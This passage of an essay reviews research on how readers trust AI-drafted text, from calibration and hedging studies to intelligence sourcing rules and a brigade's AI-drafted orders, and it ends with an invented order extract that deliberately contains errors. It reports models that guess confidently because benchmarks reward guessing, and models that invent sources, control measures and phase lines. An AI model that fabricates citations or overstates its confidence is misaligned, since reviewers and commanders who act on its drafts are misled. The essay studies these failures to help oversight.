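In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most of the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost one point instead, guessing would lose 0.4 points on average, so the model would score better by abstaining.

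Asking the model to state its confidence as a number doesn't fully solve the problem. ActuIA's *GPT more confident on difficult tasks where it makes the most mistakes* describes a 2026 preprint by Noam Michael, Don Moore and colleagues, who tested three OpenAI models, including GPT-4o. The models' confidence was least reliable on difficult tasks, where a supervisor most needs a warning. Newer models may do better.

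### How much of a model's doubt reaches the reader

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares the internal probabilities of three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, with readers' impressions. In the first experiment, 122 people each read forty of a model's answers with its usual explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's probabilities.

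Readers were much less well calibrated than the models. The measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If readers are 90 percent sure of each of a hundred answers and 55 are right, the gap is 35 points. On the multiple-choice questions, readers erred mainly by overestimating the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may have exaggerated this, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50 to 63 percent right, so a reader who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have guessed too high.

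That explanation doesn't work as well for the other result, which concerns telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models' internal probabilities scored 75 to 78 percent, but readers scored only 59 or 60 percent on the same answers. Most of the models' information about which answers were doubtful didn't reach the readers.

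In a second experiment, 179 other people read answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and their confidence in the answers closely followed the wording. Longer explanations also made readers more confident. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the barest version gave only the answer and the confidence phrase, in about nine words. The extra words did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers scored 54 percent on a measure of this ability with long explanations and 57 percent with the nine-word version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

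Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so a paragraph of reasons gave them more to read but little they could test. A long justification for a route might help a reviewer who knows the subject, but a reviewer who doesn't shouldn't treat its length as evidence.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. In those cases, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39 percent of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can find a better one, as a reviewer with the higher headquarters'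 order at hand usually can.

### Confidence that readers supply themselves

Readers may think an AI system is confident before it has expressed any confidence. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments on this. In the first, 113 participants watched an agent decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident the agent seemed from 0 to 100. The experimenters sometimes described the agent as a person and sometimes as a robot, but the same formulas generated the behaviour of both. On average, participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46.

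The difference also appeared when the agents judged which of two countries had the larger population, but it was smaller and no longer statistically significant when they judged the emotion on a face. Expectations about ability seem to be part of the cause. In the final experiment, participants first watched one algorithm choose correctly 79 percent of the time and another 54 percent. The two algorithms then performed equally well, but participants still rated the one with the better record as more confident.

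Participants in the study rated how confident the agent seemed, which isn't the same as believing it, although HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reported the study under a headline about people overestimating AI's accuracy. Some evidence links these ratings to behaviour, because in another experiment participants were more willing to change their own choice on an algorithm's advice than on a person's. The study suggests that a reviewer may start with some extra confidence in a model's draft, but it can't show how much the draft's wording adds, because none of the agents wrote anything.

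Participants also thought an agent was more confident when it answered faster, and this effect was slightly stronger for the robot. That inference is sensible with people, because hesitation often means doubt. But a model may produce a difficult paragraph as quickly as an easy one, so the thirty minutes it took to draft the brigade order at Fort Polk doesn't show which parts were hard.

### What a hedge does to the reader

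One remedy is to hedge the model's answers when they are uncertain. Kim and colleagues ran an early test of this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), in which 404 participants answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This matters for staff documents, which rarely use the first person and so would normally contain only impersonal hedges.

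Later work confirms that stated confidence influences people, sometimes harmfully. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that participants accepted an AI system's recommendations more readily when it expressed high confidence, even when the recommendations were wrong. When the system expressed less confidence than its accuracy warranted, participants rejected good advice.

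A hedge helps only if it appears on claims that are more likely to be wrong. If a model adds "this may require confirmation" to every line of a draft, the phrase won't help readers tell which claims are wrong, and they will learn to skip it. Highlighting uncertain passages likewise helps only if those passages are more likely to contain errors.

### How hedges disappear in rewriting

Even a well-placed hedge can be lost in editing. One model may summarise an analyst's report, another may fit the summary into a template and a third may turn it into a slide. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied such chains by having a single model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, rewrite texts a hundred times in succession. At each step, a fresh copy of the model received only the previous version and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran each chain a hundred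 times.

One text was an invented 195-word news article about renovating public libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details in it, and on average about nine survived a hundred rewrites, always including the name of the city. About half of the hedges were gone after one rewrite. The original article reported an argument that the budget was "likely to increase", and Ghafouri and Ferrara warn that a claim like this can reach readers without its qualification. A headquarters would use far fewer than a hundred rewrites, but losses in the first rewrite matter even to an office that uses a model once.

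The estimate for hedges is uncertain, however, because the article contained only two. The instruction to share the important parts also encouraged the model to cut, and it shortened the article to about fifty words. A model told to preserve every expression of likelihood might keep more of them.

In a second, more thorough test of tone, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short passage on artificial sweeteners and weight, from very hedged ("remains speculative") to extremely assertive ("mathematical fact"). The originals ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. After a hundred rewrites by the model, they had all moved close to 4.4, as the hedged versions became more assertive and the assertive ones less so. The model received no new evidence about sweeteners, so the final tone reflected its writing habits.

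About 200 people then read one hedged and one assertive passage and rated each from 1 to 7. They read the passages either as originally written or after the hundred rewrites and a final rewrite for a human reader.

| Rating | Hedged, original | Hedged, rewritten | Assertive, original | Assertive, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Level of confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
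| Would share the text | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Readers found both passages more credible after rewriting. The assertive passage gained as much credibility as the one that lost hedges, even though rewriting made it less certain. The originals were also deliberately odd, since few people write that a claim about sweeteners is a mathematical fact, and readers may have preferred a normal tone to a strange one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model's rewrite seems credible whatever the original tone than that removing hedges increases belief.

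The rewritten texts did not make people more inclined to use sweeteners. For the hedged passage, the intention fell slightly, though the drop could be chance. This fits the distinction between believing a text and acting on it. But willingness to share the texts rose, by a full point for the hedged passage. Staffs pass on much of what they read, so an officer who wouldn't commit troops because of a paragraph might still forward it to someone who would commit them.

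### What happens to "likely" and "low confidence"

Intelligence products are especially prone to these losses because so much of their meaning depends on a few qualifying words. For example, a report might say, "The enemy battalion is likely to withdraw across the river before Thursday," then add in a second sentence that the analysts have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one intercepted call. US rules on estimative language require the likelihood and the confidence level to be in separate sentences, so someone summarizing the report can easily leave out the confidence level.

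A model that shortens the paragraph might write, "The enemy battalion should withdraw across the river before Thursday." A second model that puts this summary into a table might write, "Enemy battalion withdraws before Thursday." A reviewer who compares the table with the original report will find the same battalion and the same day, and may well approve the table.

The missing words could change a commander's decision. Suppose moving the reserve away from the river gains one unit of advantage if the battalion leaves and loses five if it stays. The move is worthwhile only if the chance of withdrawal is above five in six, or about 83 percent. "Likely" means at most 80 percent, so the original wording doesn't justify the move. A reader who takes the table's flat statement to mean 95 percent would calculate an average gain of 0.7 units and move the reserve.

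A model can also make the opposite mistake and add estimative terms that nobody chose. If an analyst gives it rough notes containing no probabilities and asks for a finished assessment, it may write "We assess with moderate confidence" simply because the phrase is common in such documents. The assessment then looks more careful than the notes did, and the reviewer may take "moderate confidence" as a sign that someone compared the sources. Similarly, the model toned down the most assertive sweetener texts without any evidence against them, and readers then found the texts' level of confidence more appropriate.

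Comparing the draft with the analyst's original notes will show any term that a rewrite has dropped, strengthened or added. It won't show whether an added term is justified, so the reviewer has to ask the analyst what the likelihood is and how good the evidence for it is.

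## Judging how much an apparent source or official look raises belief

A trusted name can noticeably raise belief in an article even when the text is the same, though the effect may disappear within a month. It is less clear that an official look raises belief on its own. Adding an explanation to a language model's answer makes people more likely to agree with the answer, whether it is right or wrong. Adding genuine sources helps people reject some wrong answers, although most people never open one.

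### The same article under different names

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes an experiment with students in a history course at Yale. Each student read four short articles on current controversies, each with the name of a writer or publication at the end. The experimenters had prepared the articles and put a trusted name under some copies and a distrusted name under others. One article discussed whether it was yet possible to build a practical atomic submarine. Some students saw it under the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the class considered trustworthy, while others saw the same text under the name of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which only 1 percent trusted.

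The students gave their opinions five days before reading, in what looked like an unrelated survey, and again right after. Hovland and Weiss took the percentage of cases in which an opinion moved towards the article's position and subtracted the percentage in which it moved away. This net change was 23 percent for articles under trusted names and 7 percent for those under distrusted ones. Students scored about equally well on a factual quiz in both cases, so the name seems to have influenced whether they accepted the content, but not how much they learned.

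The 16-point difference is only a rough estimate, because it comes from 61 students and varied a lot by topic. The submarine article produced a net change of 36 percent under Oppenheimer's name and none under *Pravda*'s. The article on the future of cinemas produced slightly more change under a gossip columnist's name than under *Fortune*'s.

An official layout would probably raise belief in a plain draft by less than the difference Hovland and Weiss found between trusted and distrusted sources. Every article in their experiment carried a name, so the results can't separate the effect of trusting Oppenheimer from that of distrusting *Pravda*. Hovland and Weiss attributed the difference mainly to distrust, and a reviewer has no comparable reason to reject a page of plain notes.

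Four weeks later, the difference had disappeared. The net change from the students' original opinions had fallen to 12 percent for trusted sources and risen to 14 percent for distrusted ones. Psychologists call this delayed rise for distrusted sources the sleeper effect. Students still remembered the facts equally well from both kinds of source. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students no longer spontaneously connected what they had read with its supposed author, even if they could still name the author when asked.

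A warning on a model's draft could lose its effect in the same way. An officer who reads "not yet validated" above a bridge's load limit may discount the figure that day, then remember it without the warning when planning a route a month later.

### Why a rushed reviewer relies on the source

People rely on the source more in some situations than in others. Two theories explain when, and Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credit them with inspiring most of the persuasion research of their time. Both are called dual-process theories because they distinguish between thinking carefully about a message's arguments and judging the message by a simple cue.

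The psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed the heuristic-systematic model, which describes two ways people process information. In systematic processing, they work through the available information carefully. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right", to something easy to notice, such as the author's title. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, explain that people try heuristic processing first and put in more effort only if it leaves them less confident than they want to be.

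Suppose an officer wants to be 95 percent sure of a draft before signing it. Rough notes might leave the officer 60 percent sure, while the same content in a finished order might leave the officer 85 percent sure. The finished order starts the officer much closer to 95 percent, so the officer will probably stop checking sooner. Higher stakes encourage more checking because the officer wants to be surer before signing.

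In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), Richard Petty and John Cacioppo describe two routes to persuasion in their model. Readers take the central route when they are persuaded by thinking carefully about the arguments, which the model calls "elaboration", and the peripheral route when they are persuaded by cues. Which route predominates depends on the reader's motivation and ability. Distraction and a lack of knowledge about the subject both reduce ability. Even highly motivated readers may have to rely on the source's credibility if they cannot examine the message properly.

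An officer who will answer for an order, for example, has plenty of motivation to check it but can't examine several hundred claims in an hour. Both theories imply that the apparent source will then influence the officer more, and that urging the officer to be careful won't help much without more time or fewer claims.

### How well the evidence supports the two theories

In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) had about 200 students read an interview in which a university administrator praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for a proposal, such as dividing the academic year into trimesters. Students who expected to discuss the same proposal at a later session found six arguments more persuasive than two, whether or not the administrator was likeable. Those who expected to discuss something else responded to his likeability and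 not to the number of arguments.

A reader can notice that there are six arguments without thinking about any of them, so the number of arguments may also have worked as a cue. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, raised this objection and ran an experiment that avoided the problem. In it, 145 students heard a proposal to require seniors to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The strong and weak versions each made eight arguments, but the strong one relied on data and the weak one on opinions and anecdotes. Students heard that the proposal came from either a high-school class or the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, and that the exam might begin the next year or in ten years.

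The quality of the arguments mattered more to students whom the exam might affect. The expert source significantly increased agreement only among the other students. The students also judged the author's qualifications more by the arguments than by the author's description. On an 11-point scale, strong arguments raised the rating from 4.9 to 7.6, while the Carnegie Commission's name raised it from 5.7 to 6.8. A draft that gives good reasons may therefore seem to come from an expert even if nothing on the page indicates this.

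The experiment had only about 18 students per combination of conditions, and the evidence that the effect of expertise depended on relevance was barely statistically significant. Larger studies have since tested a related prediction, that the difference between strong and weak arguments matters more to people who enjoy thinking. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that a project with 2,365 participants found strong arguments more convincing overall, but did not reliably find a larger difference among people who enjoy thinking.

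A later replication at nine locations, with 1,219 participants and a revised procedure, did find the extra effect. According to *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, the effect was much smaller than in the study that introduced the procedure. These replications concern a personality trait, so they don't directly test the effect of time pressure. But they suggest that readers shift gradually between weighing arguments and relying on cues, and that some experiments will fail to detect the shift.

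### How a trusted source can bias careful reading

A credible source can also influence readers who have the time and motivation to think. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, tested this with a description of a fictional telephone answering machine. Participants were told it came from either *Consumer Reports*, an independent product-testing magazine, or a promotional pamphlet by the retailer Kmart. The arguments for the machine were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Some participants believed that their opinion would count heavily and that the machine would go on sale in their area, while others believed their opinion hardly mattered.

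| How much the opinion seemed to matter | The description | What influenced participants' opinions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | Any | The source |
| A lot | Clear arguments that conflicted with the source's credibility | The arguments |
| A lot | Clear arguments that agreed with the source's credibility | The arguments and the source |
| A lot | Ambiguous arguments | The arguments and the source, which also biased how participants read the arguments |

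The ambiguous description is the troubling case because it shows that the source can influence even a conscientious reviewer. Participants who took the task seriously thought about the content, but they had more favourable thoughts about the same mixed arguments when they believed the arguments came from *Consumer Reports*.

Intelligence is often ambiguous. A column of trucks near a river crossing could mean that a battalion is withdrawing or receiving supplies. An analyst who reads about the trucks in a finished assessment headed "Enemy withdrawal likely" may take them as a sign of withdrawal, and can honestly say afterwards that the evidence supported the judgment. This bias should matter less when checking a travel time in an order, because the distance and speed give one answer whoever wrote the order.

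The participants were motivated but had no special knowledge, since the machine was new to all of them. An expert may find the same evidence less ambiguous, in which case the source would have less influence on how they interpret it. The source could still influence experts when the evidence is ambiguous to them too.

Motivation can also make people more selective about cues. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment by Darke and colleagues in which students learned that 80 percent of students in a poll supported or opposed an exam policy. Students who would be affected by the policy were persuaded more by a poll of 1,000 people than by a poll of ten, while those who would not be affected were persuaded by both. A motivated reviewer who knows that a model can produce an official layout in seconds may give the layout less weight, while a reviewer with little at stake may trust it as much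 as before.

Another experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe shows that careful reading can serve a purpose other than accuracy. Before participants discussed an issue with a partner, Chen and colleagues prompted some to think about getting along with people and others to think about finding a valid opinion. All then read a balanced essay on the issue. Those thinking about getting along expressed opinions much closer to their partner's than the others did, although both groups read equally carefully. Similarly, a junior officer who knows that the commander likes a plan could spend an hour on the draft and still mostly find reasons to approve it.

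### Whether a scientific look persuades

In all of these experiments, readers learned something about who was behind the message. An official layout may give no such information, so studies of decoration are more relevant to judging its effect. In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that people judged the scientific reasoning in an article more favourably when it came with a picture of a brain. Other researchers failed to replicate the result in 2013.

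Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*, part of an online psychology course, treats the question as open and offers several explanations for the conflict. The effect may exist only for some people or in very specific circumstances. The pictures may also have stopped impressing people, because neuroscience was newer to the public in 2008 than five years later. If so, we can infer little from the finding about official layouts, which are already familiar to a staff officer.

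Alternatively, readers may have taken the pictures for evidence, since scientific reports don't usually include irrelevant material. That would be a sensible assumption, and a reviewer might make a similar one about an order. An eight-digit grid reference suggests that someone has plotted the point on a map, which is usually true when people wrote the order. The reviewer would then be responding to the work that seems to lie behind the reference rather than to its appearance.

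### Explanations, sources and contradictions in a model's answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and source links, two cues that often accompany a model's claims. They asked 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions online, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an answer to each question from a fictional model called Theta, then gave their own. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

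| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Likely to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. This is why participants agreed with unsupported wrong answers more often than with unsupported right ones. It also makes the differences between rows more informative than the percentages themselves.

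Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made participants much less inclined to ask Theta another question, even when the answer was wrong. Asking another question shows that a participant isn't yet satisfied, though it doesn't count as checking. Explanations often satisfied participants without giving them good reason to be satisfied.

Sources had a more useful effect, increasing agreement with right answers by 6 points and reducing agreement with wrong ones by 10. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, although four of the eight answers each of them saw had links. Participants opened at least one source for about 26 percent of the answers with links. In a preliminary study, 16 people who used ChatGPT while thinking aloud for the researchers did so about 64 percent of the time. That setting differed in several ways, but an office that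 watches its reviewers at work may also see more checking than usually takes place.

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't. Those who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer in 63 percent of cases, even though the sources were generally accurate. Participants chose whether to open a source, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect the kind of people who did.

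Unopened sources did not seem to make wrong answers more persuasive. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, participants were right about 20 percent of the time, slightly less often than those who had sources but did not open them. But some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no links. People who trust answers more when they include links would be vulnerable to a model that invents them.

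Kim and colleagues used only real, relevant sources. They warn that fake or broken links might make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone correct it, but they did not test this. Similarly, readers of an order can't tell whether an annex it cites exists until they try to find it.

Participants agreed somewhat less often with explanations that contradicted themselves. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. The answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with the contradictory explanations 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the consistent ones. The contradictions had arisen by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

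Seventy percent is still a high rate of agreement with answers that short paragraphs contradicted. In a brigade's order, two conflicting figures might be in different annexes, so a reviewer would have to remember one while reading the other.

These results can help an office decide whether to show explanations, if it also considers the consequences of each mistake. Suppose a draft contains 90 right claims and 10 wrong ones, all with sources, and the reviewer spends five minutes checking each claim that seems doubtful. If the reviewer behaved like the participants, they would accept about six more right claims and one more wrong one when explanations were added, which would save roughly 34 minutes of checking. But if an uncaught error caused a hundred minutes of rework, the office would lose far more time than it saved, even though the explanations increased the total number of correct judgments.

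### How far the results apply to orders and intelligence products

None of these experiments compared an order in its official layout with the same content in plain notes, and none used officers reviewing a document they had to sign. A direct test would give trained staff identical claims in both forms and count how often they check them. The civilian results can suggest which parts of a format are likely to matter, but they don't show how large the effect would be in a headquarters.

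The evidence that official cues raise belief is strongest for the name of the issuing organisation. Yale students gave more weight to articles under Oppenheimer's name, although he hadn't written them. A brigade's name at the top of a model's draft can mislead in the same way. The evidence for layout is much weaker, and the failed replication with brain images is a reason not to assume that official-looking decoration always persuades.

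Training could strengthen or weaken the effect of a format. In Chaiken's account, people learn rules such as "experts are usually right" from experience. An officer who has spent years reading orders from competent staffs has good reason to think that a finished order is usually sound, and may apply that rule more readily than a student would. But the officer also knows what can go wrong and faces serious consequences for missing it, which should encourage more careful reading.

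The laboratory also differs from a headquarters in that participants saw trusted and distrusted sources, or answers with and without links, while a staff officer sees nearly every order in the same official layout. If that layout reassures the officer about every line equally, the same lines will still seem most doubtful, but the officer may stop checking sooner.

Suppose a reviewer estimates that four claims have a 20, 12, 8 and 4 percent chance of being wrong, and checks any claim above 5 percent. The reviewer would check three of them. If the official layout halves all four estimates, to 10, 6, 4 and 2 percent, the reviewer would check only two, though still the two most doubtful.

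An explanation or citation can instead change how claims rank, because it may accompany one claim and not the next. If a persuasive explanation halves only the 12 percent estimate, that claim falls to 6 percent, below the one at 8 percent. A reviewer with time for two checks would then choose the wrong claim for the second check.

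## Separating what a format shows from what has been checked

An official format shows where each piece of information belongs and who should have supplied it, but not whether anyone did the work. People could trust formats because filling one in by hand usually meant doing much of the work behind it. A model can fill one in without doing that work, so a reviewer has to check each claim against something outside the draft, such as the map for a phase line or the original report for a citation.

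### How a finished order came to stand for planning

Military orders have long come after other staff work. In the U.S. Army's *FM 101 5 Staff Officers Field Manual The Staff and Combat Orders* (1940), the staff gathers the information the commander needs, prepares the details of the plan and then "translates his decision and plan into orders".

The U.S. Army's manual on planning and orders production covers the seven steps of modern Army planning. The staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops possible courses of action, tests them in a war game and compares them. The commander approves one before the staff writes the order. In 2022 the manual replaced six chapters of an older one, so a model's training data may include plenty of superseded material if it was drawn from public documents.

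The captains' Modern War Institute article summarises how doctrine divides the work. The commander frames the problem, chooses the decisive operation and accepts risk, while the staff compares options and turns the commander's guidance into documents. Most lines in a finished order therefore come from someone who can explain them. An engineer can explain a bridge's load limit, for example, and a logistics officer can explain the fuel figure. If no officer worked out a figure, a reviewer who doubts it has nobody to ask.

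Even when people wrote every order, the format was imperfect evidence of planning. An older U.S. Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, reports that trainers had seen a significant loss of units' ability to plan in detail. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduced a newer handbook meant to reverse poor planning trends at the training centres, and reminded staffs that planning is not merely a "check the box staff exercise". Some staffs evidently filled in the headings without doing all the thinking, and a model makes this much easier to do.

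The style of orders also hides the difference between a decision and a fact. The Regimental Rogue's *Notes and Quotes on Staff Duties* reproduces advice to avoid expressions such as "try to hold" and "as far as possible", because they lessen responsibility. That is good advice for commands such as "2nd Battalion seizes the hill", which a reviewer can confirm only by finding out what the commander decided. But orders state facts, such as "the hill is 24 kilometres away", just as firmly. "2nd Battalion crosses the phase line at 0330" is both a command to be there at that time and a prediction that the battalion can be, which depends on distance and speed, not on the commander's decision.

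### What the intelligence directives require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for their analytic products. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets the percentages for words such as "likely". The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

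Some of the directive's rules concern wording, and a model can follow them without any evidence. It can choose "likely" from the approved list and put the confidence level in a separate sentence. Other rules require work. Analysts should explain why they are uncertain, for example because their information is old or incomplete, and how their judgment depends on their assumptions. They should also separate the underlying information from their judgments and assess plausible alternative explanations.

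A bare "moderate confidence" therefore falls short of the standard, and a reviewer can reasonably ask for the reasons. But a model can also generate reasons that would fit almost any assessment, such as "Our confidence is limited by the small number of sources." An answer is more useful if it includes the names of the sources and the new information that would change the judgment, because a reviewer can compare these details with the reports.

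ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires each citation to be a numbered endnote. The endnote gives the source's originator, title, date and page, a description of its quality, and an identifier that lets a reader retrieve it. It also gives separate classifications for the citation, the information taken from the source and the source as a whole. Analysts must take the description of an intelligence source from the source document, and indicate and explain any substantial change.

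These requirements let a reviewer check a claim against its source. An identifier that retrieves nothing may be a typing error or a fabrication, and the claim is unsupported until someone finds the source. If the identifier works, the reviewer still has to read the cited page, because a model can cite a real report for a claim the report doesn't support. The reviewer can also compare how the draft and the original report describe where the information came from. If the draft describes an informant as "reliable" and the report describes the same informant as "untested", the draft misstates the evidence even though it cites the right report.

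Missing citations are harder to interpret. Directive 206 applies only to the types of product that agencies designate. For urgent work, including crises and time-sensitive military operations, an agency can send the product out first and reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days. It may also remove sourcing from copies at a lower classification, but it must keep the fully sourced version as the document of record. A reviewer who receives a copy without full sourcing should ask for that version. If nobody can produce it and the 30 days have passed, the missing citations are a serious warning.

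The directive defines a disseminated analytic product as one that an agency's analytic component has created and the agency has "reviewed or validated". Readers who recognise the layout may reasonably assume this review took place, but a model can reproduce the layout before anyone has reviewed the content.

### What each element records

The table lists the work that normally goes into seven elements of these documents and what a reviewer can consult to check whether the content is right.

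| Element | Work it normally records | What a model can supply without that work | Outside item that settles it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task to a subordinate unit | The commander chose a course of action, and the staff gave part of it to a suitable unit | A unit's name, a standard verb and a purpose | The record of the commander's decision, and the higher headquarters' order for the unit's designation |
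| Phase line | A planner drew a line on the map, usually along a feature that troops can recognise | A plausible code name in a plausible place in the sequence | The map overlay |
| Timing | Someone measured the route, applied a planned speed and compared the result with other units' timings | An exact clock time | The map, the planned speed and a fresh calculation |
| Source citation | An analyst read the source and used information from it | An originator, title, date and serial number in the right order | The source, open at the cited page |
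| Confidence statement | An analyst weighed the evidence and the reasoning | A standard phrase with a general reason | The source reports and the analyst's own explanation |
| Classification marking | Someone compared the content with the markings on its sources or with a classification guide | A marking on every page and paragraph | The sources' markings and the guide |
| Signature block | A named officer accepted responsibility for the document | The officer's name, rank and position | The officer, or a record of the approval |

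Checking a classification marking against an outside source shows only whether the marking is right. Markings limit who may see information based on the damage its release could do, so they aren't evidence that the information is true. An agency can correctly mark a report secret because it would reveal an informant, even if the informant was lying.

A typed signature block doesn't show that an officer has decided to take responsibility for the document. An actual signature does, but it doesn't show which lines the officer checked. A reviewer relying on someone else's approval should ask what it covered, since "I read it through" and "I recalculated the timings" justify very different levels of trust.

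Marine Corps University's *7-40 Crosswalk* describes two comparisons that a US Marine staff makes before the commander signs an order. The staff first reconciles the parts of the order with one another, then compares the order with those of higher, adjacent and subordinate commanders. The second comparison can't reveal a mistake that all the orders share. If the higher headquarters gave the wrong distance and everyone copied it, only measuring the distance will reveal the error.

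### The errors at Fort Polk

*3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026) provides the transcript of a June briefing in which the brigade's commander, Colonel Richard Ryan Bell, said that the staff sections had built their own bots and trained them on Army and division doctrine and on the brigade's own procedures and formats. The draft's correct layout therefore showed that the tool had learned those formats, but it showed little about whether a particular phase line was in the right place.

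The tool also started from a concept that officers had already worked out, so this was a fairly favourable test. The plans officer talked for twenty minutes, the intelligence and fire support officers added details, and the tool drafted the order from this within thirty minutes.

Even so, the drafts contained wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines, invented control measures and wrong travel times. These errors all fit the format, since an order that names the wrong battalion still has a battalion where one belongs. The timing errors were thirty to sixty minutes, in which a vehicle column moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers 10 to 20 kilometres. Another unit could therefore be waiting for the column at an empty junction.

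Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), which covers the same briefing, reports that Bell kept AI out of developing courses of action because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". Although he was explaining that decision, the same weakness could explain the spatial errors, since it would produce mistakes like inverted phase lines and wrong travel times. But this is one commander's impression of the tools his brigade used in April 2026, and the errors could also have come from a garbled transcript or a bad copy.

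The captains credit the section chiefs' training and discipline, rather than luck, for catching the errors. This is plausible, but some of the reviewers had just helped make the plan, which may also explain it. A fire support officer who had described the artillery plan aloud that evening would probably notice if the draft changed it. Someone equally disciplined at another headquarters would have no such memory to compare the draft with.

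*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), a study at the Marine Corps' staff college, suggests that language models may often help the people least able to spot the models' errors. It describes four planning exercises in which a small number of students could use a language model. Students used it more when working outside their own field. An Army artillery officer, for example, was much keener to use it when he had to act as a sustainment or information planner. In the final exercise, where many students worked in their own specialities, they often found its output redundant. This evidence comes from surveys and the vendor's usage data, and the students weren't necessarily drafting orders. But if the same thing happens in a headquarters, the officer who uses a model to generate the fuel paragraph may not know what a reasonable fuel figure is.

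The captains' account is a self-report, so its figure for speed is also uncertain. The captains write that they published a complete warning order, the early notice that lets subordinate units start preparing, within one hour of receiving the division's order. Bell told reporters that the brigade could do it in under half an hour. He may have been giving the best time and the captains a safer one, but neither figure comes from a controlled measurement.

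The figure of 23 hours per full order is also hard to interpret. The U.S. Army's *Training Battalions to Fight and Win in LSCO*, on large-scale combat operations, reports that trainers at the same centre recommend brigades take only 24 hours to plan and issue an order, just one hour more than this brigade took. The captains believe that most brigades take longer, but they give no figures, and one of them was the brigade's innovation officer, who had a professional interest in the tools doing well. Their list of errors is the most convincing part of the account because it goes against that interest.

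### Checking an order extract

The following extract is invented. It contains one error of each kind that the captains found, and one of those errors also makes another line dangerous.

> **3. Execution.** 2nd Battalion seizes Objective FOX by 0530 to protect the brigade's northern flank. 1st Platoon, C Company, 9th Engineers supports 2nd Battalion. 2nd Battalion leaves Assembly Area OAK at 0200 on Route BLUE, passes Checkpoint 7, and crosses Phase Line IRON (24 km) at 0330 and Phase Line STEEL (36 km) at 0430. Artillery may fire beyond Phase Line STEEL without further clearance until 0430. The site of the after-action review is to be confirmed.

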